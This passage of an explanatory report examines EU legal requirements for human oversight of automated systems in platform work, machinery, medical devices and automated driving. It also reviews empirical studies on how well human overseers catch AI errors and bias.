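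Article 11 lets the courier demand an explanation and speak to a contact person who has the authority to discuss the case. If the platform suspends her account, it must give her written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. She can ask for a review, and the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision breached her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, compensate her.

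These duties make it harder to use a nominal reviewer like those the Amsterdam court criticised at Uber. The platform has to give written reasons, and an employee has to defend them to the courier in conversation. Software can draft the letter, but an employee who hasn't looked at the case will struggle to explain why a lost signal amounts to fraud.

Most couriers can't rely on any of these rules yet. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had transposed the directive by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to an EUobserver survey summarised in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had transposed parts of it, and about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted eight states, including Germany, that had not published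 a draft.

The Commission can take states that are late in transposing the directive to the CJEU, which can fine them, but the process takes years. Until a state passes its law, couriers there have to rely on the GDPR. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) quotes Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute, who finds the delays unsurprising in countries with recent or upcoming elections. Rainone is more worried that Czechia could use the directive as a pretext for weakening labour law elsewhere.

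Transposition into national law can also weaken a precise duty. Estonia chose to transpose only the minimum. In July 2026 a ministry adviser said in Деловые ведомости's *Платформы довольны* (2026) that under the bill a human must "take part" in dismissals, account blocks and limits on pay, and that workers could demand a review if no human did. The directive requires a human to take these decisions, not just take part in them, and workers have a right to a review even without a breach. The difference may only be loose wording in the newspaper. Estonia's economy minister, Erkki Keldo, sounded firmer in ERR News' *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?*, promising that platforms would bear the burden of proof when they block an account.

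### Is a specific act easier to carry out?

Baldini, in *Human oversight in Automated Decision-Making*, observes that Article 22 of the GDPR gives little detail on how to intervene, while the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive are more concrete. But the duties within those laws also differ greatly in how concrete they are. A person who must decide whether to close an account can finish that task, whereas an overseer who must monitor a system for anomalies never knows when they have done enough.

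A specific act of review is also easier to staff, because the work grows with the number of flagged cases, not the number of people the system processes. If we assume that reviewing one passenger match takes five minutes, the EDPB's 5.45 million matches would take about 454,000 hours a year, or around 280 full-time officers across the EU. Reviewing all 924 million bookings at the same rate would take more than 47,000 officers.

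Such acts are also easier to write into law and build into software. The Commission found that by 2020 every member state had transposed the duty to review passenger matches, and some had built it into their IT systems. A system can block a file from being sent until an officer has recorded a result. But four states had failed to transpose the ban on discriminatory criteria correctly, and five had not transposed the duty to avoid discrimination in the resulting decisions.

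The reviewers also reject about four matches in five, which is some evidence that they do more than click "confirm". The conditions for review are unusually favourable, though, because the question is narrow, the reviewer can often consult a second source such as a passport record, and the review is finished before anyone approaches the passenger. The recruiter with 600 CVs has no second source that shows who would make the best store manager. Someone reviewing a courier's case is in between, because delivery records may show whether the courier collected an order but not whether she meant to cheat.

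Even a careful check covers only the cases that reach the reviewer. Passenger Information Units don't examine the hundreds of millions of travellers whom the software passes over, so their reviews can't reveal how many offenders it misses. A reviewer who sees one account closure at a time also won't notice if the software flags migrant couriers twice as often as others. The Platform Work Directive leaves such disparities to the evaluation required every two years. That duty is much more open-ended, because platforms must act on a "high risk" of discrimination but the directive sets no figure for how large a disparity has to be.

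## What do health and safety laws require?

The rules on passengers and couriers require a person to be involved before the software's output takes effect. Product-safety law instead requires the maker to first try to build a product that is safe even when nobody is watching it.

Suppose the retailer buys a driverless truck that carries pallets around its warehouse and could run someone over. The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires the manufacturer to deal with this danger in a fixed order. It must first eliminate the hazard by design or, if that is impossible, minimise the risk, for instance by making the truck too slow and light to injure anyone. It must then guard against any remaining danger, perhaps with a fence or a sensor that brakes the truck. The last step is to warn people about the risk that remains and tell them what training they need. The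 EU's Medical Devices Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), sets the same order.

The order makes sense because the later measures depend more on people. A slow truck stays slow even when workers are tired, but a warning works only if somebody notices it and acts on it every time.

Human oversight belongs near the end of this order, although it is not a separate step. An alarm or a stop button is protective equipment, but it protects people only when a trained person reacts. The Machinery Regulation therefore requires emergency stops to be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". Manufacturers must also limit the need for operators to intervene, and ensure that foreseeable human errors don't create dangerous situations. They must take ergonomic principles into account, including avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which many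 oversight jobs involve.

The truck's manufacturer therefore can't leave out the sensor and have a guard watch the truck on camera for eight hours instead. It can rely on supervision for risks that remain after design and guarding, and the regulation accepts that the state of the art may not allow every objective to be fully met. But if one missed alarm could kill someone, the manufacturer has probably turned to supervision before doing enough through design and guarding.

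### Machines that learn and move

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. In the preamble, the European Union explains that newer machines depend less on human operators and can learn to perform new actions.

The manufacturer of a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must assess the risks of the machine as sold and those that may arise as its behaviour evolves in the way the manufacturer intends. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a danger, even during a learning phase. For example, a self-driving truck may learn a quicker route to the loading bay, but not to brake later when someone steps out. If machine learning performs a safety function, such as recognising people in the truck's path, an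 outside body must assess it.

Such a machine must also be correctable "at all times" so that it stays safe, though the regulation does not specify who must be able to correct it. The machine must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year, twice the minimum period for which deployers must keep logs under the AI Act. The records serve only to prove compliance to a national authority that asks for them, so a worker injured by the truck can't obtain them under this provision.

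The regulation is most precise about people who supervise autonomous mobile machines remotely. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously, but the machine must give them a complete and accurate view of its operation and surroundings, and alert them to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need their intervention. The machine must not be able to run when the supervisory function is off.

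The supervisor can only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state, and only while they can see the area and the protective devices are working. The control system must perform its safety functions by itself even when it receives a remote order. For example, if the supervisor presses "start" while a colleague is standing in front of the truck, the truck must still protect the colleague. The truck must also work inside a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it.

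The supervisor here cannot override the protection, whereas the AI Act and the air passenger rules let a person overrule the software. This difference is reasonable because a sensor a metre from the colleague's legs is better placed to detect danger than a person looking at a screen in another building.

### Doctors as users of medical devices

A medical device may carry risks that would be unacceptable in a warehouse truck, because its manufacturer can weigh them against the benefit to patients. The European Union requires manufacturers of medical devices to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Software that marks possible tumours on lung scans will miss some, and a more sensitive version may produce so many false alarms that patients undergo needless biopsies. The manufacturer has to justify the balance it chooses between missed tumours and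 false alarms.

The manufacturer must also address "use error" by reducing the risks that come from the device's ergonomics and the place where people will use it, and by considering the users' knowledge, experience, training and physical condition. For the lung software, the user might be a radiologist reading scans at the end of a night shift. If the software's marks are faint or cover the tissue underneath, the manufacturer can't treat the resulting mistakes as the radiologist's problem alone.

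Annex I also requires software to perform repeatably, reliably and in line with its intended use. Under the classification rules, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An outside body must assess devices in those classes, and this requirement makes an AI device high-risk under the AI Act.

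None of this makes the radiologist an overseer in the AI Act's sense. The Medical Devices Regulation treats doctors as users for whom the manufacturer must design. It has no general requirement that doctors be able to disregard or reverse an output, although a doctor reading a scan usually can. A manufacturer may argue that its software is safe because a radiologist will catch the tumours it misses, but it needs evidence of how often radiologists do so when using that software.

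### Ten seconds to take the wheel

Oversight rules can set numerical limits, as the rules for automated driving do. UNECE, a United Nations body, wrote *UN Regulation No. 157*, which the EU applies when it approves new types of car. The regulation allows an automated lane-keeping system to drive on motorway-type roads while the driver does something else. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records the amendment that raised it to 130 km/h.

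When the system can't continue, it issues a "transition demand" telling the driver to take over. Any built-in display the driver was using for other activities must switch off immediately, according to UNECE's introduction to the rules. The warning must become more insistent within four seconds. The car keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver hasn't taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" to stop, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the demand. The manoeuvre may begin at once if the car or the system has a severe failure.

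At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. The regulation therefore requires the car to brake or swerve by itself to avoid an imminent collision, rather than relying on the driver. For events the system knows about in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the demand for the driver to take over must come early enough for the car to stop in time if the driver never responds.

The system must also check that the driver is available to take over. It must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt. If the driver seems unavailable, for instance because they have fallen asleep, the system must warn them, and it must issue a transition demand if the warning has gone on for 15 seconds.

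An engineer can test each of these requirements with a stopwatch. Article 14 of the AI Act sets no comparable figure, and a single figure would hardly suit products as different as lung scanners and CV-screening programs. But a provider could set a figure for each product and then test whether people can meet it. The driving rules also include a fallback for when the person does nothing, which many office systems lack. For example, if a recruiter doesn't respond in time, a CV-screening program may send the rejections anyway.

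### Does Article 14 still apply to these products?

Which AI Act requirements apply to a product depends on which section of the Act's Annex I lists the relevant product law. For laws in Section A, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly alongside the product law. For laws in Section B, only a few of the Act's provisions apply, and they don't include Article 14, which covers human oversight. The AI Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved machinery from Section A to Section B and left medical devices in Section A.

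| Product | Place in Annex I | Does Article 14 apply directly? | Main source of oversight requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Section B, formerly A | No | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements to follow by 2 August 2028 |
| Medical devices | Section A | Yes, for high-risk devices from 2 August 2028, unless the Commission limits it | AI Act and Medical Devices Regulation |
| Cars | Section B, as before | No | Vehicle approval rules, including UN Regulation No. 157 |

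The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and give a consistent level of protection. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to show that they comply. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, points out that the existing safety requirements still apply in full in the meantime. The obligation is weaker for cars, where the Commission only has to take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when it writes certain new rules.

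The move leaves a gap on the user's side. The list of provisions that the Commission must carry over includes the design requirements and some of the provider's other duties, but not Article 26. The retailer therefore has no AI Act duty to give the truck's supervisor the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It has to look to workplace safety law instead. (If the truck's software also assigned tasks to warehouse staff based on their behaviour, that use would fall under Annex III, and Articles 14 and 26 would apply to it directly.)

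For medical devices, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit the AI Act's requirements because product law already gives equivalent or better protection. Article 14 is among the provisions it may limit. The product rules on use error cover some of what Article 14 requires, such as a display that doctors can read correctly, but they would hardly justify removing the requirement that doctors be able to override the software. The Commission can't use this power to limit Article 26, so hospitals will keep their duties as deployers.

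Parliament had also wanted to move medical devices to Section B. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that such devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose any meaningful obligations. The Council's preference for applying both laws in parallel prevailed, according to the industry association MedTech Europe, which now hopes to change the result through a revision of the device rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission's December 2025 proposal for that revision would make device law the primary framework. Parliament is expected to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a Council progress report.

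Health Action International's objection is partly valid for machinery too. The Commission's duty to fill the gap there answers much of the objection, but the Commission has already missed one deadline under the AI Act. If it misses the August 2028 deadline, high-risk machines will have no equivalent of Article 14 beyond what the Machinery Regulation already contains.

### The employer's duty and the worker's

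Directive 89/391/EEC, the EU's framework law on safety at work, requires employers to ensure the safety and health of workers "in every aspect related to the work". Article 6 sets an order of priority much like the one for products. The employer must avoid risks, evaluate those it can't avoid and combat them at source. Measures that protect everyone take priority over those that protect individuals, and instructions to workers come last. In the warehouse, the retailer should separate the truck's route from the walkway before it hands out high-visibility vests.

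The same article requires employers to adapt work to the individual to reduce monotonous work and work at a fixed pace. An overseer who has to clear an alert every eight seconds for a whole shift therefore has a health and safety complaint, regardless of what the AI Act requires.

Article 13 makes each worker responsible for taking care, "as far as possible", of their own safety and that of anyone else affected by what they do or fail to do at work. Workers must use machines correctly, leave safety devices in place, and report serious and immediate dangers and any shortcomings in protection. National law makes this a personal duty. In Germany, for example, section 15 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires workers to take care according to their abilities and their employer's instructions.

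Article 13 goes further than the AI Act, which places no duty on the overseer as such. A supervisor who switches off the truck's sensor to save time breaches their own duty. But workers only have to do what is possible given their training and instructions, and a supervisor with twelve trucks and one screen can't watch them all. Under Article 5(3), the worker's obligations don't reduce the employer's responsibility, so the retailer can't use Article 13 to shift responsibility for an unworkable job to the supervisor.

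Article 13 concerns safety and health, so it doesn't oblige the recruiter to protect applicants from an unfair ranking.

The Platform Work Directive adds rules for management by software. Under Article 12, platforms must evaluate the risks that their automated systems pose to workers' safety and health, including accidents and psychological and ergonomic risks. They must also introduce preventive measures and check whether the systems' safeguards suit those risks. They may not use the systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers or endanger their health. If a delivery app allows so little time that couriers jump red lights, the platform should allow more time rather than just remind them to ride carefully.

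Article 12 covers only people who have, or whom the law presumes to have, an employment relationship. Unlike the directive's rule on account closures, it excludes genuinely self-employed couriers, even if they work to the same on-screen countdown as employed couriers.

### When is it safe to stop?

The warehouse truck has an obvious safe state, which is standing still with its load on the floor. Even physical systems don't always have one. A car that stops in a motorway lane, for example, may cause a collision. The Machinery Regulation therefore doesn't require an emergency stop on machines where it wouldn't reduce the danger. Still, engineers can usually work out in advance which state is least dangerous and build the machine to reach it.

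That is harder with decisions about people, because someone still has to make them after the software is switched off. Suppose a benefits office finds that its program wrongly rejects disabled applicants and switches it off. The wrong rejections stop, but new applicants may wait weeks for money they need for rent. If the office approves everyone in the meantime, it pays some people who aren't entitled to benefits and may later demand the money back. Each option harms somebody, and choosing between them is a policy decision that a programmer shouldn't make alone.

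The earlier steps in the order of protection are also harder to apply in hiring and benefits than in warehouses. Designers can remove some hazards, for example by leaving out data that leads to discrimination, but they cannot fence people off from an unfair decision or detect unfairness with a sensor, as they can detect a person. The law therefore relies more on human overseers in hiring and benefits, although a wrong rejection is much harder to see than a truck heading for a colleague.

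An organisation can still decide beforehand what happens when it stops the software. A benefits office can keep paying existing claimants until an official has reviewed their cases, and have enough staff on call to process urgent new claims by hand. A platform can leave a courier's account open during a review unless customers are in immediate danger. These defaults cost money and sometimes benefit people who turn out not to deserve it, but without them an overseer may hesitate to stop the software.

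## Do overseers catch a system's errors?

An overseer can correct most of a system's errors and still leave more errors than the system made. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. The overseer reverses 60% of the wrong outputs, which leaves 20 errors. But the overseer also reverses 5% of the 950 right outputs, which adds about 48 errors and brings the total to about 68.

In general, oversight reduces the number of errors only if

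share of errors caught × error rate > share of right outputs wrongly reversed × (1 − error rate)

In the example, the left side is 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 and the right side is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so oversight increases errors. The condition becomes harder to meet as the system improves. If the system is wrong in 20% of cases, the overseer must be more than 4 times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a right one. At an error rate of 5%, the overseer must be more than 19 times as likely, and at 1%, more than 99 times.

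The formula assumes that every reversal turns a wrong output into a right one or a right output into a wrong one, which is true of yes-or-no decisions but not of rankings. If an applicant who belongs in the top ten is ranked 340th and a recruiter moves them to 200th, the recruiter has noticed the error but not corrected it. The formula also counts all errors equally. A doctor who orders five needless scans and finds one tumour the software missed has added four errors overall, though the patients are probably better off. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, allow for this by judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They also warn that overseers can introduce errors of their own.

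In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) proved a closely related condition and applied it to seven clinical data sets. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then gave a final answer. The table applies the formula above to three of these data sets, counting a final answer that differs from the AI's as a reversal.

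| Case | AI error rate | Errors caught | Right outputs wrongly reversed | Errors before and after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 5% | 60% | 5% | 50 → 68 |
| Knee scans | 20% | 66% | 20% | 306 → 352 |
| Ulcerative colitis videos | 20% | 63% | 10% | 869 → 683 |
| Colorectal lesion videos | 27% | 42% | 5% | 2,865 → 2,090 |

The doctors who read knee scans caught about the same share of the AI's errors as those who read colitis videos, but they rejected right answers twice as often. Their main problem was trusting the AI too little. In 238 of their 249 wrong rejections, the radiologist stuck to their own wrong first diagnosis. The doctors who assessed colorectal lesions caught a smaller share of errors than the overseer in the example, but they still helped a great deal because the tool was wrong so often.

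The doctors' final answers were more accurate than both the AI's answers and their own first answers in only three of the seven data sets. In all three, their first answers were already slightly more accurate than the AI's.

### Do people with AI do better than AI alone?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found the same pattern. It measured differences in Hedges' g, which is the gap between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

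In one of those experiments, people alone scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). They did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed that comparison. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some individual figures may be wrong. But the overall pattern matches the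 earlier analysis, which covered almost entirely different studies. It is also consistent with three randomised medical trials from 2024 to 2026 described in *AI Consilium* (2026), none of which showed that doctors using AI did better than the AI alone.

A hospital that wants better diagnoses can be pleased that its doctors do better with AI than without it. But oversight under the AI Act is meant to reduce the risks that the system creates, so the relevant comparison is with the system running alone. By that comparison, the results are discouraging on average. They are worst where the system is better than the people overseeing it, and organisations have most reason to buy accurate systems.

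A serious objection to this evidence is that the people studied usually had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback, and those conditions tended to have better results, though the difference was uncertain. People may therefore do better once they have worked with a system for months and learned where it fails. That is plausible for a radiologist who receives biopsy results, but less so for the recruiter with 600 CVs, who never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

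### What happens when the advice is wrong?

Averages can hide what people do when the system is wrong, and those cases matter most for oversight. A much-cited 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested this with 27 radiologists. They rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

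Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the system's suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. Experience helped a lot, but even very experienced radiologists rated most scans incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, so the figures don't apply directly to hospitals.

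Later experiments with chatbots found smaller effects in the same direction. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan on diagnosing six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% on diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for the others.

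In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues gave 46 doctors an assistant that cites medical sources. The doctors' accuracy on dermatology questions rose from 71% to 83%. After seeing the assistant's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers of their own and abandoned 23 right ones. They were more likely to abandon a right answer when a source seemed to support the assistant's wrong one. In those cases they kept only 8 of 23 right answers, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought no source supported the assistant. The assistant alone might have been more accurate than the doctors using it. The published figures imply that it was right on about 87% of the 192 questions for which three doctors rated its sources.

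How common automation bias looks depends partly on how researchers count it. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where they had been right and the assistant wrong. Those 17 cases are only 2% of all 736 decisions. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports the second kind of figure. In its randomised trial, pathologists' accuracy fell in 0.6% of observations after they saw the AI's answer, and improved more often than that. This is reassuring about the tool as a whole, but it doesn't show how often the pathologists resisted the AI when it was wrong, which is an overseer's job.

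How often people catch errors also depends on the type of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Each person checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of errors that they couldn't recognise without understanding the reporting rules. In one table the AI's figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know those rules, and only 21% of participants left it unchanged.

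A recruiter would probably be good at catching the first kind of error, such as a misread date. A poorly founded judgement that a candidate lacks leadership experience is closer to the third kind, because nothing on the page contradicts it.

Many of these experiments use people with little at stake. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online workers to do tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four without automation bias used experts on tasks that resembled their real work. Results from online workers therefore probably overstate the problem for trained staff. But experts can show automation bias too, as Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists did when reading mammograms.

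### How often do officials overrule a system?

Polish job centres used a system to profile unemployed people from 2014 to 2019. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, staff questioned each person in a computer-based interview, and the system scored each item of data from 0 to 8. The total put the person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could get. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third profile often received little help.

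The clerks had the final say, but they changed the result in just under one case in 100, according to early statistics reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Most lacked the time to consider cases in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. The score determines her protection, which ranges from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button and close monitoring. Officers can raise the score, but a 2014 study found that they left it unchanged in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Eticas' outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, concludes from the same percentage that the algorithm in effect makes the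 decision.

That conclusion goes too far, since even a careful overseer changes few outputs of an accurate system. But a low override rate does limit the share of errors that overseers could have caught, which can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. The Polish clerks overrode the system in 1% of cases, so they could have caught half of its errors only if it was wrong in 2% of cases or fewer. A scored questionnaire is unlikely to have sorted people that accurately. The clerks' own explanations are better evidence than the override rate, since people who say they had no time to check probably didn't check.

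The ceiling is less informative for VioGén because nobody knows how many scores were wrong. Officers changed 5% of scores, so they could have caught half of the errors if up to 10% of scores were wrong. If a woman with a high score suffers no further attack, the score may have been too high, or the police protection may have worked. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times report, describes how police accepted a "low risk" score for Lobna Hemid in 2022 and sent her home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. According to the same report, the system has reduced repeat attacks overall. In January 2025 the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the system after questions about its effectiveness (The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025).

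Neither a high nor a low override rate proves that an overseer is catching a system's errors. The overseer in the opening example had a high rate, changing about 78 outputs in 1,000, but 48 of those changes were mistakes.

### Where has human review done well?

The best contrary evidence comes from breast screening. In MASAI, a Swedish trial led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, more than 105,000 women had either the usual screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening supported by AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones.

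Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual method. False alarm rates were similar, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without, and the radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. Results from January 2026 showed that cancers discovered between screening rounds, many of which an earlier scan might have shown, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 without). Few studies follow patients that long. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits but usually measured short-term task performance, not what happened to patients.

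MASAI differed from most office work in several ways. Specialist breast radiologists looked at every scan, so nobody could approve a result without opening the file. The software mainly decided how much human attention each scan got, rather than proposing a verdict for someone to confirm. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the work, although it couldn't show that the division was the cause. In MASAI, a false alarm led only to further tests, which would usually reveal the mistake before treatment began.

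The MASAI trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, and had no group in which the AI decided alone. It shows that a well-designed combination of radiologists and AI can improve on an already good human service, but not how many of the software's errors the radiologists caught.

The review of air passenger matches succeeds for a different reason. By the reviewers' own count, about four in five matches are false, so a reviewer improves the result even if they are somewhat more likely to reject a true match than a false one. If an employer's CV program misplaces 2% of applicants, however, the recruiter must be 49 times as likely to change a wrong ranking as a right one just to avoid adding errors overall.

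### Why do people miss errors?

Overseers miss errors partly because errors are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Later experiments suggested that when targets are rare, people become readier to answer "nothing there", which also reduces false alarms. The change is therefore partly sensible, but it makes overseers less likely to catch a rare serious mistake. It also suggests that many laboratory results are too optimistic in one respect. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the test cases in the mammography experiment and half of the cases in the Pakistani trial, far more than a usable system should produce.

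Attention also fades with time. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. This mainly affects people who watch a screen and wait for something to happen, such as the supervisor of a driverless truck. Someone who reads files has more to do, but may start to skim after many files.

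Checking takes effort. To find out whether a score of 41 is fair, the recruiter has to read the CV, which is the work the program was supposed to save. Even a little extra effort matters. Beck and colleagues required some participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and these participants made fewer corrections. They missed more errors but also changed fewer correct figures, so their accuracy did not suffer. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference. Time pressure may have a different effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue abandoned a correct judgement in favour of wrong AI advice in about 7% of 560 assessments. They did so no more often when they were short of time, but their estimates were further off.

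An overseer may also notice a mistake and not correct it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, notes in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if the system was right. The Polish clerks had that fear. A clerk who overrules the system can no longer blame it for a bad result and has only their own judgement to justify the decision.

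Finally, people can lose the skill that oversight depends on. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

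The study was observational, so something else may also have changed, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. Three months is a surprisingly short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, and they may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off. Lost skill and reduced attention would both be problems for oversight. The AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, but a doctor who is competent when the hospital installs the software may not be a year later. The loss would matter most when somebody presses the stop button, because the same doctors would then have to examine every patient unaided.

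## Can overseers correct a system's bias?

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, has tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory AI system. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports its experiment with 1,411 people who work in hiring or banking in Italy and Germany.

The researchers recruited 528 members of the public to play the applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for job performance, and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The researchers then trained two kinds of AI on the results. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality.

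Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic AI. The AI graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic, so the generic AI's screen might show two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female". The instructions warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

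Without AI, the professionals favoured women, choosing the woman in an otherwise equal pair about 54.2% of the time. A one-step advantage in education, income or interview score had a smaller effect than being a woman. They were also 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an applicant from the other country.

The AI's advice had little influence. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. They also rated the two as equally fair, although they knew which one they were using.

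Even this slight influence changed the pattern of choices. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, reports that the bias against men disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the generic AI. The full report finds that reversal among male professionals and a weaker effect among women. The fair AI did not change German professionals' bias against Italians. The generic AI, which favoured Germans, worsened the bias against Italians, especially among Italian professionals, who had shown none without it.

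Oversight therefore failed both because the professionals let through some of the generic AI's discrimination and because they added their own to the fair AI's advice. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. An earlier summary, EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), stressed that the overseers largely ignored the AI. Both descriptions fit the 55% figure.

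The professionals also had a reason to follow the generic AI, because the researchers paid those in hiring for each sum their recruit solved. Always following the generic AI would have given them recruits who solved 65 sums on average, against 61 with the fair AI. The people they actually chose solved about 60, no better than a random pick. (The researchers trained and tested the AI on the same 528 applicants, so its advantage may be overstated.)

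### What the professionals said, and how far the results go

The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals, who tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. One from a German bank said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most didn't know whether their company had an organised way of preventing discrimination. They wanted guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Article 14 relies on overseers to protect applicants' rights, but these overseers saw themselves mainly as company representatives.

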